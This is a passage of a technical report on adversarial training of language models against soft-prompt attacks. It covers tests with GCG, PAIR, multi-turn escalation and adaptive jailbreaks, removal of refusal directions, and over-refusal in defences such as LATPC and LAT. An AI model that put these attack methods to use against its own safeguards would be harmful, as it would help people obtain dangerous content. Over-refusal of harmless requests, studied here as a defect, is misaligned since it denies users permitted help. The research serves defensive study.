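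Another useful test is to train one new soft prompt to reach the benign target and another to produce harmful answers. If only the second succeeds, the model has learned to refuse near the benign target but remains vulnerable elsewhere. Attackers can exploit this weakness directly if the model's weights are public. If the model is available only through a chat window, they can't use soft prompts, but text prompts might still elicit harmful answers.

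Fu and Wang divide text attacks into token-level attacks, which insert or change tokens, and prompt-level attacks, which rewrite the whole request. GCG belongs to the first group and PAIR to the second. A GCG suffix is fairly similar to a soft prompt, so if GCG succeeds where new soft prompts failed, the likely explanations are the suffix's position, its length, or a weak search for soft prompts. If PAIR succeeds and GCG doesn't, the model has learned to resist extra tokens but not rewording.

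If a model trained against a universal soft prompt failed against human-written jailbreaks, that would suggest the soft prompt doesn't reproduce what those jailbreaks do inside the model. Adversarial Tuning was weaker against human-written jailbreaks than against automated attacks.

Attacks over several messages pose a different problem because the harm can lie in the conversation as a whole. An attacker might start with the history of a dangerous substance and ask for a little more detail each time, until the last message is just "and the amounts?", which is harmless by itself. Soft prompt training on single requests gives the model no practice with such conversations, so failure would be evidence of a gap in the training data as much as of a weak adversary.

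An adaptive attacker could look for text that hides the signs of harm the model now relies on, or interfere after the answer has begun. If the model failed against such attacks, it would have done well on the earlier tests partly because those attacks weren't suited to beating its defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

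A model that passes all five tests may still be vulnerable to an attack nobody tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Carlini's observation that it is unclear how to check whether a model resists every text jailbreak, because the worst text is so hard to search for.

### From soft prompts to text

Soft prompts seem to offer a way around that search. Since text also enters the model as embeddings, the strongest soft prompt of k vectors is at least as strong as any text prefix of k tokens. For a request x, this means that

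$$\max_{t \in V^k} L(\theta, [E(t); x]) \;\le\; \max_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} L(\theta, [P; x])$$

Here V is the vocabulary, E(t) contains the embeddings of the text t, and L is the loss, which is high when the model fails to refuse. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the left side has about 10⁹⁰ candidates, while a search on the right side can follow gradients.

The inequality is true, but training may find a soft prompt much weaker than the best one, whose success rate is on the right side. Suppose training finds one that obtains harmful answers to 3% of requests. The inequality would still hold if the best text prefix succeeded on 20% and the best soft prompt on 60%, but the developer would have measured only the 3%.

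The search may also spend time on embeddings that no text can produce. *MixAT* notes that models trained on altered embeddings often remain vulnerable to a varied set of text attacks. Its method rewrites the request persuasively, then alters the embeddings of the rewritten version. With this method, at least one attack succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with over 50% for earlier defences. A developer could similarly place the soft prompt before rewritten requests as well as plain ones.

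The inequality also applies only to prefixes of exactly k tokens. A soft prompt of 20 vectors can't stand in for every prefix of 100 tokens, or for any suffix. The tokens of a suffix can attend to the request before them, so their effect can depend on it in ways that a soft prompt at the start can't reproduce. The argument doesn't cover PAIR either, which replaces x with a different text.

Sharing one soft prompt across requests leaves a larger gap. Suppose there are ten harmful requests, and each is unlocked by a different prompt that works on none of the others. Any shared prompt can succeed on at most one of the ten, so even a perfect search would find a success rate of only 10%, while an attacker who can choose a different prompt for each request succeeds every time. The developer can check for this by fitting a separate soft prompt to each request in a sample. The extra compute matters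 less than it would during training, because the model's weights are already final.

### Short attacks in training, long attacks in use

The gap in length between training and attack suffixes may matter less than the inequality suggests. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that the length of the adversarial suffixes used in training has to grow only with the square root of the length of those used in attacks.

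Their proof uses the kind of simplified model that Fu and Wang later extended to embeddings, with N worked examples in the input, each with d entries. The adversary adds M more examples after them and shifts each by a limited distance, in imitation of an adversarial suffix. If M is M_train during training and M_test afterwards, the error under attack is at most of the order of

$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

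Only the last term depends on the length of the attacks, and it stays the same as long as M_train grows in proportion to √M_test.

For an attack of 100 tokens, training on suffixes of 10 tokens, the square root of the attack length, makes the fraction in the last term 100²/10⁴ = 1. Training on 20 tokens reduces it to 1/16, and training on 5 raises it to 16. If the attack grows from 100 tokens to 400, doubling the training length from 10 to 20 returns the fraction to 1.

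The relation describes how the two lengths have to grow together, but it doesn't give a safe length for either. It leaves out an unknown constant, and the factor N² can keep the last term large even when the fraction is 1. Training on 10 tokens may therefore not be enough to stop an attack of 100.

The theorem concerns adversarial suffixes in this simplified model, which has no words or refusals. It assumes that neither length is much greater than N and that the limit on each shift grows with √d. Like the later theorem, it replaces the training loss with an upper bound and assumes that training continues forever. It doesn't support applying the same arithmetic to soft prompts, which would match 20 vectors to an attack of 400 tokens, because its adversary fits a new suffix to every input, while a universal soft prompt is a fixed prefix.

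Fu and colleagues also tested the relation on five language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each model against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. The success rate of GCG test attacks rose with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the relation specifically involves a square root, since many other ratios that rise with attack length and fall with training length would also correlate with the success rate.

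The relation was less consistent for four other suffix attacks, and none of them showed a significant correlation in Llama 3 8B. For two of these attacks, this was mostly because training had pushed their success rates close to zero, which left little variation to explain. Still, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

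Fu and colleagues then tried two attacks that don't use suffixes. The table shows their success rates by the length of the suffixes in training:

| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 55% |
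| PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 26% |

Training on even short suffixes gave substantial protection against both PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception uses a fixed template, and training on 20-token suffixes stopped it completely in both models. PAIR still succeeded on about half the requests to Vicuna, however long the training suffixes were. If soft prompts behave in the same way, a developer who finds that PAIR still works would gain little from adding more vectors to the prompt and would do better to train on reworded requests.

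## Over-refusal and other side effects

Over-refusal is the most predictable side effect of training against a soft prompt. The inner step moves the model's representations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones. The outer step then trains the model to refuse in that region, so it can learn to refuse harmless requests too.

### How the refusal threshold moves

Suppose a model gives each request a single score for harmfulness and refuses if the score is above 6:

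| Requests | Score | Score with the soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | 4, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Harmful requests | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5 |

Without the soft prompt, the model decides every case correctly. The soft prompt lowers all scores by 4, so the model complies with all three harmful requests. If the model relies only on this score, it needs a threshold below 3 to refuse them. At 2.5, it refuses every harmful request with or without the soft prompt, but it also refuses three of the five harmless requests when users send them without it.

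The retain loss limits this damage only for the kinds of harmless request it includes. If it includes only ordinary ones, a threshold of 3.5 incurs no penalty, and the model refuses two of the three disguised harmful requests and both of the harmless ones that look dangerous (lookalikes). Adding the lookalikes to the retain loss raises the threshold again, and the model goes back to answering the disguised harmful requests at 4 and 5.

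The developer wants the model to resolve this conflict by learning a second sign of harm that the soft prompt leaves intact. But the model can also get every case in the table right through the detection shortcut, using a threshold of 2 when the soft prompt is present and 6 when it is absent. A low over-refusal rate is therefore a good sign only if the model has also become more resistant to text attacks.

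### Where lookalikes lie

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides evidence that refusal spreads to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. During safety training, models learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of the harmful examples, such as the events they mention or the way they ask for help. These parts are called refusal triggers. When the researchers rewrote harmless requests in three stages to make them progressively less like the triggers, the refusal rate fell. Models were also more likely to refuse requests whose hidden representations were closer to those of the triggers.

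In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden representations of 100 harmful and 100 ordinary harmless requests in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes separated these two groups well, but they classified most of 100 lookalikes from OR-Bench (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) as harmful. The result was the same with 1,000 requests of each kind. When the researchers converted Llama's representations of lookalikes into likely next words, they found both "sure" and "unfortunately".

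The paper concludes that training a model to refuse harmful requests will inevitably make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, because similar representations lead to similar weight updates. The probe results don't support so strong a claim. The harmful requests came from a jailbreak collection and the ordinary ones from Alpaca, so the probes may have learned to recognise sensitive subjects instead of harmful intent. A model could still represent the difference in intent along a direction that the probes didn't need to separate the two datasets.

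### LATPC

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) try to reduce over-refusal in two ways. Their method, LATPC, trains against a more selective version of the refusal direction, then corrects the deployed model's representations of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The selection starts with pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. For each pair, the program subtracts the harmless representation at the last token from the harmful one. It then calculates the mean and variance of each entry of these differences over all pairs, and keeps the 30% of entries with the lowest variance. Suppose two pairs have differences (2, 5) and (2, −1). Both entries have a mean of 2, but their variances are 0 and 9, so only the first entry differs consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

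During training, the simulated attack changes a harmful request's representation h to

$$h' = h - \lambda\,(M \odot \bar D)$$

where D̄ is the mean difference, M is 1 for the selected entries and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ is 0.6. In the example, the attack subtracts (1.2, 0) from every harmful request. Like a universal soft prompt, this adversary is shared and pushes requests towards the harmless side. One weakness of the selection rule is that an entry that hardly differs between harmful and harmless requests also has a low variance, so the program may select entries whose removal does almost nothing.

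The outer step trains small added matrices so that the model refuses under this attack. The data contain 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 128 harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. The program recalculates the differences at each step from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

At deployment, a linear classifier in each layer estimates the probability that a request is a lookalike instead of an ordinary harmless request. If the probability exceeds a limit P₀, the program moves the representation along the classifier's weight vector w by

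$$\delta = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - w\cdot h - b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

which is just far enough to bring the probability down to P₀. Suppose w is (3, 4), b is 0, P₀ is 10% and a request is at (1, 0.2). The classifier gives it a probability of 98%, and δ is −1.2, so the program moves it 1.2 units towards the ordinary harmless requests.

Yi and colleagues measured over-refusal on 130 harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones, counting both direct and indirect refusals. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, along with the success rates of two attacks on HarmBench requests. Adaptive Attack is a specific method that finds prompts by random search.

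| Training | Over-refusal | PAIR | Adaptive Attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 62.4% | 91.8% | 62.6% |
| Refusal training | 18.6% | 40.3% | 87.4% | 62.9% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 44.6% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 62.2% |
| ReFAT | 29.2% | 23.9% | 88.1% | 62.4% |
| LATPC | 26.2% | 17.0% | 13.8% | 63.1% |

The paper's abstract highlights a fall in over-refusal from 29.2% with ReFAT to 26.2% with LATPC. That is a difference of about four requests out of 130, which could easily be due to chance. LATPC's rate was also 2.6 times the original model's. On the other models, LATPC and ReFAT had similar rates in Mistral 7B (45.0% and 45.7%) and Qwen2 7B (29.7% and 31.0%), but LATPC was clearly worse in Gemma 7B (33.1% and 23.8%).

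A separate experiment, with and without the correction at deployment, casts doubt on the main figure:

| Model | Over-refusal, without → with correction | Adaptive Attack, without → with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% → 36.2% | 67.9% → 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.1% → 45.0% | 10.7% → 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.5% → 33.1% | 0% → 0% |

Here the full method's over-refusal rate for Llama is 36.2%, not 26.2%, while the two sets of results agree for Mistral and Gemma. The 26.2% figure may be the mistake, because the stated improvement of 16.1 points also matches 36.2%. If so, LATPC refuses more harmless prompts than ReFAT for Llama as well.

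The correction substantially reduced over-refusal in all three models. But it moves representations towards those of harmless requests, much as a jailbreak does, and its classifier is trained without harmful requests. The classifier may well mistake a harmful request for a harmless lookalike, in which case the correction would help the attacker. This would explain why attacks on Mistral succeeded more than twice as often with the correction, although Yi and colleagues attribute the increase to Mistral's weaker safety training. Attacks on Llama became much less successful, which neither explanation predicts.

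Yi and colleagues also plotted the hidden representations of Llama 3 8B before and after adversarial training. In the deeper layers, lookalikes were close to ordinary harmless requests before training and between the harmless and harmful groups afterwards. This fits the threshold example, in which the region that triggers refusal expands towards harmless requests. It conflicts somewhat with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose probes classified lookalikes as harmful even without such training. A two-dimensional plot hides most of the differences between representations, so the two results may describe different aspects of the same representations.

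### A more concentrated form of refusal

Adversarial training can also change which attacks a model is vulnerable to. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. One had only its original safety training, another had adversarial training on its embeddings, and the third had an early form of latent adversarial training, with perturbations in the fourth layer.

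Abbas and colleagues calculated the difference between the hidden representations of a harmful and a harmless instruction at layer 14, for 100 such pairs. Singular value decomposition splits these differences into perpendicular components and shows how much of the variance each explains. The first two components explained about 74% after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. Latent adversarial training therefore concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected the perturbations to spread it over more.

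The researchers then removed a refusal direction from every layer and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. The model with latent adversarial training resisted the removal of directions calculated from the other two models somewhat better. But when the researchers removed each model's own direction, the latent-trained model refused only 16.9% of requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the embedding-trained model. Removing the latent-trained model's direction also reduced refusals the most in all three models.

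The benefit is modest, and Abbas and colleagues call it "not definitive". The new weakness is also uncertain, because the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could be due to chance in a test of this size. The gap with embedding training is too large to be due to chance. Only someone with access to the model's hidden layers can use this attack.

A soft prompt could concentrate refusal in the same way or have the opposite effect. Unlike the perturbations in this experiment, ReFAT specifically targets the refusal direction, and it made models much harder to attack by removing that direction. A soft prompt trained to reach the benign target should work more like ReFAT, but the developer can check by recalculating the refusal direction after training, then removing it to see whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

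### Loss of general capability

Other defences in this report usually lowered MMLU scores by no more than a few points, but MMLU can miss serious damage. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, compared targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), continuous adversarial training (CAT) and their own method on several measures. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and the first column gives accuracy on harmless requests from HarmBench:

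| Model and training | Harmless requests | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 99% | 75.4% | 63.0% | 7.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 92% | 45.8% | 61.3% | 7.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 92% | 67.7% | 60.5% | 6.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, personality alignment | 99% | 73.7% | 61.4% | 7.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 78% | 24.4% | 46.4% | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 7B, LAT | 13% | 7.7% | 43.8% | 1.89 |
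| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 67% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 5.55 |
| Llama 2 7B, personality alignment | 79% | 24.3% | 46.4% | 6.18 |

LAT made Llama 2 almost useless but lowered its MMLU score by less than three points. It lowered Llama 3's GSM8K score by 30 points and its MMLU score by less than two.

These comparisons need some caution because Le and colleagues propose a rival method, Latent Personality Alignment. It uses the same kind of hidden-layer adversary as LAT but trains on 66 statements about personality instead of harmful requests. The model learns to agree with statements that describe desirable traits and disagree with the others while the adversary pushes it towards the wrong answer. The paper reports a worst performance loss of 0.9%, but in its own results Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell by 7.6%. The version in the table also gave Llama 2 little protection, reducing GCG's success rate only from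 40% to 34% of requests.

The method did not solve over-refusal either. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 especially hard lookalikes, its over-refusal rate was 97.3%, compared with 99.6% for LAT. Le and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but both models refused nearly all of the prompts in the set.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, reports a better result with a revised version that trains only on undesirable traits. The original Qwen3 8B refused 53% of the same lookalikes, compared with 66% after training with the revised method and 99% after LAT. The two trained models had similarly low attack success rates, so similarly robust models can differ in how much they over-refuse. The paper explains that capability tests miss the problem because they ask plain, uncontroversial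 questions, which even a very cautious model will answer.

That is usually true, but Xhonneux and colleagues found refusals on MMLU itself when they put its questions in the usual chat template. The original Zephyr 7B refused none of the 5,700 questions, but it refused 217 after training with CAT and 308 after training with R2D2. The other models trained with CAT or CAPO each refused at most 20.

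A damaged model can also appear robust. When Merzouk and colleagues paired the personality statements with randomly shuffled answers, training could still reduce attack success to a low level, but only with a severe loss of general knowledge.

*SecPO* (2026) contains the closest test with an adversary resembling a soft prompt. It studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. In one set of experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the adversary trained ten vectors for each example, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The outer step trained the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

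The researchers tried three positions for the vectors. With the vectors at sentence boundaries, increasing the inner step from five updates to ten had these effects:

| Measure | Five updates | Ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| GSM8K | 83.0% | 69.7% |

The stronger adversary improved robustness by about one percentage point but greatly reduced the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. None of the six configurations balanced robustness and capability better than training on fixed text attacks, which also led to a lower attack success rate. These vectors were fitted to each example and trained on answers, so a universal soft prompt aimed at a benign target might behave differently. Still, the result is a strong reason to measure capability whenever the inner step is made stronger.

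### Reducing the side effects

Better training can reduce over-refusal without any adversary. *OR-Bench* (2024) found notably less over-refusal in Llama 3 than in earlier Llama models, and in Claude 3.5 than in Claude 3. For a model trained against a soft prompt, the main ways to reduce over-refusal are the retain loss, training data that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, and correction at deployment.

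A retain loss on ordinary requests is necessary but not enough to prevent over-refusal. According to Merzouk and colleagues, targeted LAT uses about 165,000 harmless prompts to preserve usefulness, yet the resulting model still refused 99% of the difficult lookalikes. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) instead train a model under attack to reproduce its own safe behaviour on the same request without the attack. They report little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but such questions would not reveal over-refusal.

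The developer can also avoid teaching some unnecessary refusals. If the soft prompt has erased a request, the model should no longer refuse. *STShield* (2025), which combines a loss on normal requests with attacks on embeddings, uses a judge to set the training target because the attacks do not always succeed. A developer using soft prompts could similarly skip training on any harmful request that the model already refuses without the soft prompt and does not answer harmfully with it.

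Adding harmless prompts that look harmful to the training data addresses over-refusal more directly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a way to generate these prompts in 18 categories, including figures of speech, fiction, historical discussion and words with both a dangerous and an innocent meaning. One filter removes prompts that a safety classifier flags as harmful, and a second removes those that the model being trained does not answer properly. The second filter leaves reliable examples of normal answers, but it also discards the harmless prompts that the model already refuses, so training on the rest mainly prevents new over-refusal.

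Training on lookalikes does not guarantee that a model will stop over-refusing. LATPC included 128 of them, but without its correction at deployment, Llama still refused more than half of the lookalikes in the test. The 128 may have been too few among 10,000 other requests.

Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the influence of the harmful requests that most resemble lookalikes. Their defence moves harmful representations away from their original positions, and gives request i in a training batch the weight

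$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}$$

where sᵢ is its cosine similarity to the average lookalike and T controls how unequal the weights are. With T = 1, two requests with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The defence also trains the model on refusals that come after the opening of a harmful answer, so that it relies less on refusing at the first word.

In Llama 3 8B, the two changes together reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench from 74.7% to 41.7%, while the attack success rate on HarmBench stayed at about 11%. In Mistral 7B, over-refusal fell from 50.0% to 27.9%, but the attack success rate doubled from 11.3% to 22.7%. The same weights could multiply the refusal terms in the outer loss of soft prompt training. But the model could then be trained least to refuse harmful requests that look almost harmless, which are a natural choice for an attacker.

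Correction at deployment is the easiest option to add or adjust later because it doesn't change the trained weights. But anyone with a copy of the weights can omit it, and LATPC's results on Mistral show that the correction can weaken the defence.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies in a model trained against a universal soft prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues and *STShield* combine losses on harmless requests with embedding attacks fitted to each request, while ReFAT and LATPC combine lookalikes with hidden-layer attacks shared across requests. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding uses a universal soft prompt and a loss that preserves answers to harmless requests, but that loss trains the prompt, not the model. A first experiment could train the same model with and without lookalikes, placing the soft prompt before half of the lookalikes, and compare over-refusal at the same attack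 success rate.
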